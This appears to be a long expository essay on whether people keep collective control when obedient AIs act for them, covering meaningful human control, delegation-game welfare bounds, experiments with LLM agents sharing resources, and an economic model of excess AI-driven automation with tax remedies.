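Philosophers reached a similar idea of control through the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions. The tracing condition requires that a system's actions be traceable to at least one suitable human who designed or operated it. The tracking condition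 requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts, so that it would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different.

They adapt tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final and leave the room. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final, which Federer also won. You come back, see him win, and switch off the television. Play resumes later and Federer wins again. Your belief that he is this year's champion is true and you have good grounds for it, but you do not know it, because you would have believed it even if he had lost. The farmers' water level matched their vote by luck in the same way. They voted for 20 metres and the level was 20 metres, but it would have been the same whatever they voted for.

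Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that a system can achieve worthy human goals and still not be under meaningful human control. They also describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. The caretaker made much the same mistake by tracking the farmers' contentment, which until that spring had always coincided with their decisions.

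*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classic engineering theories, which focus on the causal link between a controller and a machine. The tracking condition requires the machine's behaviour to vary with people's reasons and intentions. A caretaker that overheard the farmers' decisions at the village pub and then carried them out would meet this condition.

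But the condition requires only that a system track human reasons, without specifying whose. An AI that tracked the reasons of one executive could meet it while ignoring everyone else. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) identifies choosing whose reasons to track, and what to do when they conflict, as a primary challenge for the approach. A passenger in a self-driving car may not mind it missing a stop sign to get home in time for the football, but the car must also obey traffic law. Kozlovski adds that even after we weigh all the reasons, they may not favour a single action. So collective control also needs a way to get from many people's reasons to one decision.

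### Setting goals and reaching them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control by what people want to achieve rather than by the machine. Control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone ..." and to achieve them reliably. Travelling faster than light does not meet this definition because it is unattainable, and winning the lottery without cheating does not because nobody can do it reliably. Making sure that the sun rises does not because it will rise anyway. The farmers' goal of 20 metres was also a foregone conclusion, because the caretaker would have held the water there without them.

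The two accounts differ over where goals come from. The tracking account takes people's reasons as given, and its test is whether a system follows them. Chin and colleagues also consider whether people can form and revise goals. By their standard, a government too deadlocked to pass any bill has lost control, even if its civil servants would faithfully carry out whatever it passed. The board would be in the same position if it had no rule for breaking its cycle. But people can be in control without controlling every part of a system, as a shepherd with a dog can steer a flock without commanding each sheep.

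Chin and colleagues' account is too generous in letting observers infer a group's goals from its behaviour, as one might say that mathematicians as a field aim to discover mathematical truths. By that method, we could say that ten farmers who drain their aquifer had the goal of draining it and reliably achieved it. To tell whether a group is in control, we need evidence of its goals that is independent of the outcome, such as a vote, an agreement or a stated plan.

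### Individuals, groups and humanity

Whether people are in control depends on which people we mean. Chin and colleagues apply their definition at three scales. At each scale, they examine how people set goals, how people pursue those goals through a loop of sensing, deciding and acting, whether people have enough capacity, and whether their goals fit together.

A person who has no one to coordinate with can still lose control while her AI does everything she asks. Chin and colleagues cite experiments in which an AI assistant helped people work on fractions but left them less able to solve later problems alone. After the researchers withdrew the assistant without warning, these people solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had an assistant.

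Coordinated groups range from small firms to the international system. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mocking the country's pro-democracy movement. According to the company's investigation, staff had asked an AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with an existing slogan. Seven people reportedly approved the campaign in four stages, some without opening the attachments, and someone added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. The company's approval procedure could have stopped the promotion, but nobody used it to do so.

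Delegation makes lapses like this more likely, because AIs can carry on with old instructions while a group is making new decisions. If the farmers vote for restraint, nothing changes until somebody gives the ten AIs new goals. Chin and colleagues also warn about groups that let AI write their strategy. Such tools tend to favour easily measured targets, like revenue growth, so a group's official goals can drift from its values without any one decision being clearly wrong. But Chin and colleagues suggest that AI could also help large numbers of people deliberate, which might give some groups a joint intention they would otherwise lack.

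Humanity is the largest of the three and the hardest to fit to the definition, because it has no central authority and no explicit objectives. Chin and colleagues argue that its goals emerge from countless interactions, many of which now pass through AI. In a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, switching on the algorithmic feed made people's political attitudes more conservative, and the shift persisted after they switched back to a chronological feed. This is a problem for any definition based on responsiveness, because if AI shapes what people intend, an outcome can match their intentions even though they don't control it.

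Their best example of control by humanity is the ozone layer. Scientists noticed that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and it has begun to recover. But humanity formed the joint intention behind the ban through a treaty between states, which are coordinated groups with their own ways of making decisions. Without such a procedure, it is hard to say what humanity jointly intends, and so hard to say that it is in control.

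## Strategic interdependence: obedient AIs in one another's way

The ten farmers can know exactly what they jointly want and still not get it, because what each AI can achieve for its farmer depends on how much the other nine pump. With the right model, we can calculate how much worse off this strategic interdependence leaves people whose AIs never disobey.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) describes *n* principals who each delegate fully to one of *n* agents, so only the agents act. Each combination of the agents' actions gives every agent and every principal a payoff, which measures how well the result fits their own goals. A delegation game therefore consists of two games with the same moves, one for the agents and one for the principals.

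In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road, and either road becomes congested if both cars take it.

| | Payoffs of cars 1 and 2 | Payoffs of passengers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Car 1 motorway, car 2 beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Car 1 beachfront, car 2 motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Both take the beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

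Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it. The passengers get 2 and 3, although they could have had 4 and 6. This is partly because car 1 does not share its passenger's taste for the scenic road, which Sourbut and colleagues call a control problem. It is also because the cars get in each other's way, which is a cooperation problem. Even by their own goals, the cars get a total of 6 on the same road, when they would have got 8 on separate roads.

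Sourbut and colleagues measure both kinds of problem with four numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. It puts both sets of payoffs on a common scale and subtracts half the distance between them from 1. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.
- **Individual capability** is the share of the available payoff that an agent obtains, given what the others do. If its worst action would earn 0 and its best 10, an agent that earns 9 scores 0.9.
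- **Collective alignment** is how close the agents' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest total payoff. It is 1 only if all the agents want the same thing.
- **Collective capability** is how far the agents avoid the harm that their separate incentives would otherwise do. Agents that do no better than in the worst equilibrium score 0, and agents that reach the highest possible total score 1. It makes no difference whether they get there through contracts, norms or conversation.

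An obedient AI scores 1 on both individual measures. But Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent, so every combination of their values occurs in some game. Alignment depends on the payoffs, and capability on how the agents play. To change individual alignment alone, one can keep the agents' game as it is and change the principals' payoffs. To change collective alignment alone, one can change the agents' payoffs and then adjust the principals' so that each principal's payoffs differ from its agent's as much as before.

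Perfect obedience therefore does not logically imply any particular level of cooperation. But in practice the two may well increase together, since an AI that plans well for its principal may also be good at negotiating.

### Losing almost everything with perfect obedience

Suppose two obedient AIs can each hold back or defect, and *d* is a number between 0 and 1. The table lists the first principal's payoff, then the second's.

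| | AI 2 holds back | AI 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI 1 holds back** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 + *d* |
| **AI 1 defects** | 1 + *d*, 0 | *d*, *d* |

Defecting earns 1 + *d* instead of 1 if the other AI holds back, and *d* instead of 0 if the other AI defects. Defecting is better by *d* either way, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Each principal then gets *d*, although each would have gotten 1 if both AIs had held back.

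To compare losses across games, Sourbut and colleagues divide the shortfall by the whole welfare range, which runs from everyone getting their worst payoff to everyone getting their best. Here the worst is 0 and the best is 1 + *d*, so the principals lose (1 − *d*)/(1 + *d*) of the range. This is 82% at *d* = 0.1 and 98% at *d* = 0.01. The loss approaches 100% as *d* approaches 0, even though both AIs always obey.

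The same measure can be applied to the ten farmers. A farmer does best if she alone pumps heavily, earning $4,000 more than if all ten held back. She does worst if she alone holds back, earning $9,000 less. If all ten pump heavily, each loses $5,000, which is 38% of the $13,000 range between the best and worst results. If the damage from each heavy pumper rises to $4,000 per farm, the loss is 95% of the new range.

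In the two-player game, the principals lose the most when each AI gains the least by defecting. At *d* = 0.01, each AI defects to gain only 0.01. If each gave the other principal's payoff slightly more than 1% of the weight it gives its own principal's, neither would defect. But an AI that did this against its principal's wishes would be disobedient, and its principal would get nothing if the other AI did not do the same.

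### Where the losses come from

Sourbut and colleagues' main theorem puts an upper limit on how far the principals' total welfare falls short of the best they could have. In words:

loss ≤ misalignment + *r* × (individual mistakes + failed cooperation) + mismatched weights

The misalignment term adds up how far each agent's preferences are from its principal's, giving more weight to principals with more at stake. The mistakes term is how much worse the worst equilibrium becomes when agents fall somewhat short of their best responses. The failed cooperation term is the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best total, multiplied by the fraction of that gap that the agents' collective capability does not close. The factor *r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units.

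The last term is needed because agents may weigh people against one another in the wrong proportions. Suppose two AIs can bring about an outcome worth 3 to Rosa and 0 to Sam, or one worth 0 to Rosa and 2 to Sam. They choose whichever has the higher total, but Sam's AI records his payoffs at twice their size, so they choose Sam's outcome by 4 to 3. Both AIs have exactly their principals' preferences, since changing the scale does not change what anyone prefers. The result is Pareto-efficient, but its true total is 2 when it could have been 3.

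If every AI is obedient, the terms for misalignment and mistakes are zero, but the other two remain. In the two-player game, failed cooperation accounts for the entire loss of 1 − *d* per principal.

Collective alignment enters the theorem only through the last term, but Sourbut and colleagues show separately that it also limits the total payoff the agents can achieve. The further apart their interests are, the further the best total can fall below the sum of what each would get from its favourite outcome. For example, each car would get 6 from its favourite outcome, but the most they can get together is 8, not 12.

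Even people with nearly identical interests are not necessarily safe, as Sourbut and colleagues show with a version of the traveller's dilemma. Two AIs each name a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100. If the numbers match, both principals receive that amount. Otherwise, the principal whose AI named the lower number receives that amount plus $2, and the other receives the lower amount minus $1.

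The principals' payoffs never differ by more than $3, and they could have $100 each. But if one AI names 100, the other can earn its principal $101 by naming 99. The first then does better by naming 98, and so on down to 1. The only equilibrium gives each principal $1, a loss of 98% of the range. As the highest number grows, the principals' interests become almost identical, while the loss approaches 100%. But this argument requires each AI to expect the other to follow the same reasoning down to 1. An AI that expects its counterpart to name 90 will name 89, which leaves both principals fairly well off.

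Tiny mistakes can do just as much harm. Suppose two companies' AIs each choose between a new payment system and an old one, with these invented payoffs. The new system earns a company $100 if both adopt it and $1 otherwise. The old one earns 99 cents if both use it and nothing otherwise. The new system is always the best choice, so if neither AI makes a mistake, each company earns $100. But if both AIs are on the old system, each loses only one cent by failing to switch. If they tolerate errors of that size, each company may end up with 99 cents. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such a game exists for any margin of error. They add that small errors do much less harm in many games, because nearly perfect play in those games always stays close to a true equilibrium.

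### How the measures matter in random games

These proofs show that such results are possible, but not how common they are. To explore more typical cases, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten possible outcomes. They held three measures at 0.9, varied the fourth from 0 to 1, and averaged the principals' welfare over 25 games at each step.

Welfare rose as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the paper attributes to the ease of coordinating in small games. Collective alignment also capped welfare, even when conditions were otherwise ideal. Results were broadly similar in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, though the theorem's limit was less tight there.

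Part of this pattern follows from the method. For instance, setting collective capability higher makes the program discard outcomes that are worse for the agents. Random payoffs are also unlikely to resemble those of a shared aquifer, so the averages are a poor guide to how much obedient AIs would harm people there.

Sourbut and colleagues also tried to estimate the four measures from samples of play, and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. Observing each agent alone does not show how well the agents would do together. A developer could therefore test every AI thoroughly for obedience and still not know the AIs' collective capability.

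### Reasons to want an AI with different goals

So far the agents' goals have been fixed. In 1985 the economist John Vickers examined what happens when owners can choose those goals, and found that a firm may earn more profit if its manager pursues something other than profit.

Suppose a town has only one shop. If a competitor opens, the shop does better to share the market than to start a price war, so a competitor who knows this moves in. But if the owner lets an AI set her prices, and the AI will defend the shop's market share however much money it loses, a competitor who knows this stays away. The owner remains the only seller and earns more because her AI does not share her goal.

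When two firms both try this, they can end up worse off. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 1 − *Q*, where *Q* is the total quantity they sell. If the rival sells *s*, a profit-maximising AI sells (1 − *s*)/2. When both firms have such an AI, each sells 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9.

Suppose a firm tells its AI to value each unit sold at *b* on top of the profit. The AI then sells (1 + *b* − *s*)/2. If both firms can choose *b*, each firm's best choice is (1 − *b*′)/4, where *b*′ is the other firm's choice, so both settle on 1/5. The table gives a firm's profit for each combination of AIs.

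| | Rival's AI maximises profit | Rival's AI also values sales |
|---|---|---|
| **Own AI maximises profit** | 0.111 | 0.071 |
| **Own AI also values sales** | 0.124 | 0.080 |

A firm earns more with an AI that values sales as well as profit, whichever AI its rival has, because the rival's AI expects the extra output and produces less. But when both firms appoint such AIs, each sells 2/5, the price falls to 1/5, and each firm's profit drops from 1/9 to 2/25. The owners therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in choosing their AIs.

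Buyers gain more from the lower price than the sellers lose. If the sellers regained joint control over their output, they would be a cartel. A group's loss of collective control can therefore benefit people outside the group.

Which way owners distort their agents' goals depends on how their firms compete. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd find that owners reward managers with more than the marginal profit from their decisions when firms compete on quantity, and less when they compete on price.

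The tactic works only if the rival knows the AI's goals and believes that the owner will not secretly change them. Otherwise the rival has no reason to cut back, and the extra output lowers the owner's profit. AI could make this commitment easier because an owner can show a rival her AI's instructions, while she can't show a human manager's temperament. But she can rewrite those instructions in seconds, so the rival would need some assurance that she won't.

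Commitment can help or harm a group. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports experiments in which delegating to an autonomous agent kept people from adjusting their strategy during a game in response to others' behaviour. It also cites evidence that delegation can make people more selfish and more willing to cheat.

An AI that values sales would score below 1 on individual alignment, because its owner wants only profit. But she deliberately chose its goals and it pursues them, so it is obedient in the ordinary sense and she has individual control. Strategic interdependence can therefore give principals a reason to sacrifice alignment without losing control of their AIs.

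### Language models that share a resource

Early experiments on how language-model agents share resources, such as GovSim (2024), used small groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated AI assistants for 512 users. Three language models, instructed to be either selfish or collectively minded, wrote strategies and then turned them into code.

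In one game, each assistant could harvest a shared resource with restraint or take twice as much. If everyone in a group took the larger amount while the stock was full, they destroyed it for good. After each generation, users tended to copy the model and instructions of others whose assistants had earned more.

In groups of 4, users' total payoff ended up 91% of the way from the lowest possible to the highest, compared with 15% in groups of 64. The share of users with collectively minded assistants was 56% in the small groups and 19% in the large ones. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperative assistants, whose success attracts imitators, whereas a large group nearly always includes some selfish ones.

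Even without selfish users, welfare reached only about 50% of the range in groups of 64 made up entirely of collectively minded strategies from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

The simulation isolates interdependence well, because the assistants largely followed the attitude their users chose for them. But the assistants could not communicate, and the users cared only about payoffs. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of the risks, not as a forecast.

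Agents cooperated more in other tests. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents draw on a shared pool for 12 rounds. When all four had equal power, five of the six models in the main comparison sustained the pool in every run. When one agent, the "king", moved last and could take everything that was left, only one model sustained it in every run, and survival rates fell by an average of 77%.

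Some of this cooperation may be habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six agents with 40 units each could contribute to a pool. If the pool fell short of 120, they risked losing whatever they had kept. Four of the five models contributed even when that risk was zero and contributing could not help anyone.

With neutral wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid an average of 18 units at zero risk. When the instructions added that only its own payoff mattered, it paid 0.3. Other models responded less to this change, and Haiku still paid its usual share when the risk was real. But if cooperation depends partly on a default that principals can switch off, making AIs more obedient to selfish principals may weaken that cooperation.

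Cooperation by habit can also be fragile. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, with each agent paying exactly its fair share. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one agent with Qwen3-235B, which usually stopped paying in the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

Agents can get in one another's way even when their interests hardly conflict. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one job each and a last chance to finish it on either of two servers. Server A could handle six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish eight. They told each agent to complete its own job and showed all nine a record that A had recovered from a failure.

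Four of the five models sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs, while B stood idle. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9 jobs. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of about 74%, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

An agent that expected the other eight to choose A would have had a two-in-three chance of a place on A and a certain place on B, so this was not a prisoner's dilemma. The agents were therefore not fully competent at pursuing their own goals, though they did not know how many rivals they had. When Ezaki and colleagues told Claude Haiku 5.5 that nine agents remained, it still chose A every time.

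Some models did better when they had a way to behave differently from their copies. Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents random numbers with no instructions about how to use them. When each of the nine agents in a group had a different number, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 6 without numbers. When all nine had the same number, it completed 5.1. Both conditions used the same set of numbers, and Sol chose A almost equally often in each, so the improvement came entirely from how the choices were spread within each group. Haiku kept choosing A regardless of the numbers.

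### One agent each, and principals who only watch

Sourbut and colleagues assume that each principal has exactly one agent and that only agents can act. They leave other arrangements to future work. Their model therefore does not cover two farmers who share an AI, or a company that runs a thousand AIs.

It also assumes that the farmer does nothing while her AI pumps. In reality she can telephone her neighbours, switch off the pump or campaign for a legal limit, and contracts or other commitments may change what the AIs can achieve together. Including such steps would mean adding the principals' own moves to the game. Those moves would not always help. Choosing an AI is one of them, and it cost the two sellers more than a quarter of their profits.

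## Externalities: costs that no principal has reason to count

Separate choices can add up to a good joint result even when people depend on one another for almost everything they use. The best-known account of when this happens is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which has three conditions:

- Markets are complete. Everything that people care about has a price, including goods for a certain date or circumstance, such as an umbrella tomorrow if it rains, and buyers know what they are getting.
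- Buyers and sellers are price-takers, meaning that each is too small to affect prices.
- There are no externalities.

Suppose that everyone buys what she likes best among the things she can afford, every firm makes as much profit as it can, and supply equals demand. The theorem states that the outcome is then Pareto-efficient.

To see why, suppose another possible outcome were better for Rosa and worse for nobody. Rosa could not have afforded her new goods at the market prices, or she would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their old ones, or they could have spent the difference on something they liked more. Together, the new goods therefore cost more than everyone's income. But that income comes from selling what people own, including their labour, and from firms' profits. Firms already make as much profit as they can at those prices, so no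 possible production plan yields goods worth more than that income, and the better outcome cannot exist.

Obedient AIs could do all the buying and selling in this proof. The proof also allows people to affect one another through prices, which full separability does not. When city-dwellers buy second homes in a village, local buyers pay more, but local sellers gain what the buyers lose. Heavy groundwater pumping is different, because nobody gains the money that the neighbours spend on lifting water from deeper down.

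As with the private ponds, efficiency does not guarantee fairness. It also does not guarantee collective control, because prices respond to what people buy and sell. If a town votes for lower rents, the vote does not lower them until somebody builds houses, moves away or changes the law.

The theorem is also a poor guide to partial repairs. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for efficiency fails, meeting the others more fully may make the outcome worse. For instance, more competition brings firms closer to being price-takers, but it can also give each firm less reason to care about damage they all share.

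### Seven firms with the same customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a market where this happens, with *N* identical firms whose workers are also their customers. Each worker does one task for a wage of 1. An AI can do the task for 0.3, so automating it saves *s* = 0.7. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and integrating AI into the rest gets steadily harder. A firm that automates a share α of its tasks pays *k*α²/2 per original worker in integration costs, with *k* = 1 in this example.

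On average, laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend half their income on what these firms sell. Each automated task therefore removes ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 from the firms' total sales. The firms share those sales equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only ℓ/*N*.

Automating slightly more saves a firm *s*, costs it ℓ/*N* in sales and adds *k*α to its integration costs. The firm stops automating when the saving equals the two costs, at α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*. If the owners chose one rate for all the firms to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole sales loss, ℓ, and stop at (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. The gap between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

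| | Tasks automated | Gain in profit per original worker | Workers' income (1 = no automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, or all firms acting jointly | 35% | 0.061 | 0.76 |
| Two competing firms | 53% | 0.046 | 0.63 |
| Seven competing firms | 65% | 0.016 | 0.55 |
| Very many competing firms | 70% | 0 | 0.51 |

With very many firms, competition uses up the entire gain in profit, while workers lose almost half their income.

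Every firm in the model foresees all of this. Suppose each of the seven owners has an obedient AI that decides how many people to employ. It can show her the table above, and it will still automate 65% of the tasks, because that is best for her whatever the other six firms do. If it stopped at 35% while the others automated 65%, she would lose 0.045 per worker and end up with less profit than before AI arrived. Her six rivals would gain 0.015 each, or 0.09 in total, which is more than she would lose. But like the farmer who holds back alone, she would bear the whole cost herself.

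With no integration costs, the model can become a prisoner's dilemma as stark as the one on the aquifer. If laid-off workers recover none of their lost income and had spent 90% of their wages on the firms' goods, each automated task still saves 0.7 but now eliminates 0.9 in sales. Two or more competing firms will replace everyone and together lose 0.2 per worker.

### Whose optimum it is

The 35% rate is best for the owners. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider a planner who cares about wages. With these numbers, a planner who weighted workers' income half as much as profits would allow no automation. Seven owners who could bind one another to 35% would collectively control their automation rate, but their workers would have no share in that control.

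Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the excess automation as pure waste, since it leaves both owners and workers worse off than they would be at the joint optimum. This leaves out customers from outside the sector. In the basic model the firms always produce and sell the same quantity, so when spending falls, the price falls too. If outside customers spend as much on the sector's goods as the firms originally paid in wages, the price is about 8% lower at 65% automation than at 35%. An agreement among the owners to hold automation at 35% would therefore also keep prices up, much as a cartel would. It would still help the sector's workers, whose income would be more than a third higher.

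### Why better AI can widen the gap

AI can improve by getting cheaper or by producing more. Once the owners would jointly want some automation, cheaper AI does not widen the gap between how much the firms automate and how much would be best for the owners jointly. If the cost of an automated task falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the share of tasks the seven firms automate rises from 65% to 85%, and the joint optimum rises from 35% to 55%. The two rise equally because a firm saves the same amount whether or not its rivals automate.

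Now suppose an AI produces 10% more per task than a worker. A firm that automates more than its rivals then has more to sell and takes a larger share of customers' spending. All seven firms have this incentive, but when they all act on it, none gains share. With the same outside customers as before, the firms now automate 75% of tasks, while the rate that maximises their total profit stays at 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

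The wider gap does not mean that people are worse off overall. The extra output lowers prices, so each dollar buys more, but the model measures welfare only in dollars. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that this measure understates what consumers gain from more productive AI.

### A tax equal to the uncounted loss

The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that whoever causes an externality should pay a tax equal to the harm done to others. In the example, each task a firm automates costs its six rivals a total of 0.30 in sales. A tax of 0.30 per automated task reduces the firm's saving from 0.7 to 0.4. Its own lost sales of 0.05 reduce this to 0.35, so it automates 35% of its tasks. If AI also produces 10% more per task, the tax has to rise to about 0.41 to offset the firm's incentive to win customers from its rivals.

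Most other remedies fail in the model because they do not change whether a firm gains by automating one more task. A tax on profits takes the same fraction however much the firm automates, so the most profitable rate of automation is the same before and after tax. A universal basic income adds the same amount to sales however many people the firm lays off. Retraining helps, because workers who find good jobs keep spending. Giving workers a share of the profits helps only slightly, and the seven firms would still automate 61% of tasks even if they handed over all their profits. Voluntary agreements between firms do not hold, since each firm gains by breaking them.

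Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only an automation tax can fully correct the problem. Their verdict on basic income covers only an unconditional payment out of general revenue. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, accepts the automation tax but disputes that verdict. He would let companies avoid the tax by sharing their gains, for instance through a four-day week at full pay.

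The owners' support for a tax would depend on where the money went. If the government returned it to the firms in equal lump sums, the firms would get the full gain of the joint optimum, 0.061 per worker. If the government kept it, they would end up 0.044 below where they were before AI, and would prefer competing without the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour spending the money on displaced workers, which would restore some of the firms' sales but would not refund their tax.

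A government would also have to measure automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that an AI "worker" has no salary to tax. Taxing what companies pay for outside AI models is easier, but it would encourage some companies to build their own. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll and purchasing records would allow a rough estimate of automation, and they show that even an imprecise tax would help. They also warn that a tax in one country could drive automation abroad.

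Current US taxes encourage firms to replace workers with AI. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective tax rate at 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment. Part of what a firm saves by replacing a worker is therefore tax revenue that the public loses.

### What the model leaves out

The example keeps wages fixed, although layoffs would normally push them down and make automation less attractive. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that lower wages narrow the gap between how much the firms automate and their joint optimum, but don't close it, because each firm still bears only a seventh of the lost sales it causes. At a wage of 0.8, the seven firms automate 46% of tasks, while the joint optimum is 22%.

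A more serious objection concerns what owners do with the money they save by automating. The basic model assumes that they spend none of it in the sector. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), a reply to a viral story about an AI-driven economic collapse, argues more generally that every dollar of output is a dollar of income to someone. Owners either spend their income or save it, and their savings finance investment. Automation also lowers prices, so people can buy more. The reply predates *The AI Layoff Trap*, which does consider owners' spending. If owners spend half their profits in the sector, the seven firms automate 61% instead of 65%. But the model still counts money that owners spend in other industries as lost, even though it creates jobs there.

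Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that modelling a single sector understates the problem, because workers who lose their jobs in one industry buy less from all the others. But owners' extra spending and investment would also reach other industries. Finding out which effect is larger requires a model of the whole economy.

In the model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), workers spend everything they earn, while owners save more as they get richer. If the government and central bank do nothing, automation moves income from workers to owners, spending falls, and the economy slumps. As in the layoff trap, each firm ignores the sales that other firms lose when it automates. But if the central bank sets interest rates to maintain full employment, the same advance in AI produces a boom, and workers eventually consume more than before.

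This is good evidence that policies other than an automation tax can correct the externality. The central bank might not be able to do this alone, however. At first it would have to accept higher inflation to keep people in work, and later it might need negative interest rates. Fornaro and Wolf therefore also recommend employment subsidies or labour tax cuts. They argue that policy may determine whether AI leads to a slump or a boom.

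Investment can also keep spending up without creating many jobs. Krugman (2026) writes in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* that a typical data centre for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running, while the same money invested elsewhere in the US economy would support more than 10,000 jobs. He argues that spending on data centres has so far displaced other investment, so owners who reinvest their savings in AI may do little for the workers they replaced.

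The example fixes the price of AI at 0.3 per task, but suppliers with market power could raise it. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, find that displaced workers can suffer "double harm". Cheap AI may lower their real wages, and a later price rise may lower them again.

Some firms may automate too little. AI often has to learn a job from the person who does it, and that person can obstruct the training. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) shows that firms that pay only wages may then train AI more slowly and adopt it less often than is efficient. The paper cites Meta, which began recording employees' keystrokes and screens in April 2026 to train its AI systems. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme, and Meta had scaled it back by June.

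### Evidence from layoffs in 2026

The model's result depends heavily on how quickly displaced workers recover their income. If they recover all of it, the gap disappears. If they move into better-paid jobs, their extra spending benefits every firm, and competing firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect incomplete recovery because workers in earlier waves of displacement had large, lasting losses in earnings.

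News of layoffs is weaker evidence that firms are heading into the trap than it seems. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of them unnecessary. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite this as such evidence. Brunner (2026), in *The Economics of AI Anxiety*, attributes the cuts at Block, Snap and Amazon to overhiring during the pandemic. One executive told *The Wall Street Journal* that AI had provided "air cover" for layoffs.

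Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also report that more than 100,000 tech workers lost their jobs in 2025, and that employers cited AI as a primary driver in more than half the cases. Employers have a reason to blame AI rather than admit that they hired too many people. The figures also don't measure how many of the workers soon found other jobs, and they leave out young people whom firms never hired.

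The sign of the trap would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competitors. Ordinary automation can also eliminate jobs, but it normally raises profits by making production cheaper. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking at customer support, software services and banks' back offices. In March they wrote that displacement had not yet reached the scale or speed at which the effect would show, and that they had identified a vulnerability, not an active crisis.

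Forecasts of AI's economic effects vary widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In its extreme scenario, nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, yet the economy grows by 15% a year. Mass displacement and rapid growth can therefore occur together, though a sector that relies on those workers as customers could still suffer.

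### Which externalities AI enlarges

Delegating to AI makes each action cheaper, which increases externalities that grow with the number of actions. It can also increase the harm per action. The faster AI replaces workers, the less time they have to find other jobs, and the more each layoff reduces spending. An obedient AI that looks for the cheapest way to reach its principal's goal will also find more ways to leave the cost to other people. A human manager might reject some of these out of sympathy or embarrassment, but an obedient AI will do so only if its principal wants it to.

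AI could shrink other externalities by making harm cheaper to measure. Markets are often incomplete because tracking thousands of small effects and billing for them is too expensive. On the aquifer, AIs could read a meter on every well, estimate each farm's effect on the water table and charge for it automatically. If one heavy pumper were charged $9,000 for the damage she does to her neighbours, the charge would outweigh the $4,000 she earns from heavy pumping. But somebody must have the authority to collect it. The firms in the layoff trap already know exactly how much harm they do, but they won't change what they do until someone makes them pay for it.

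Other harms are hard to price even with excellent data. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) describes the economist Joshua Gans's idea of a "meaning externality". When a firm publicly shows that a machine can do a job, people who still do that job may find it less worthwhile, even if they keep their positions and pay. Their loss does not appear in any wage or price that an AI could look up.

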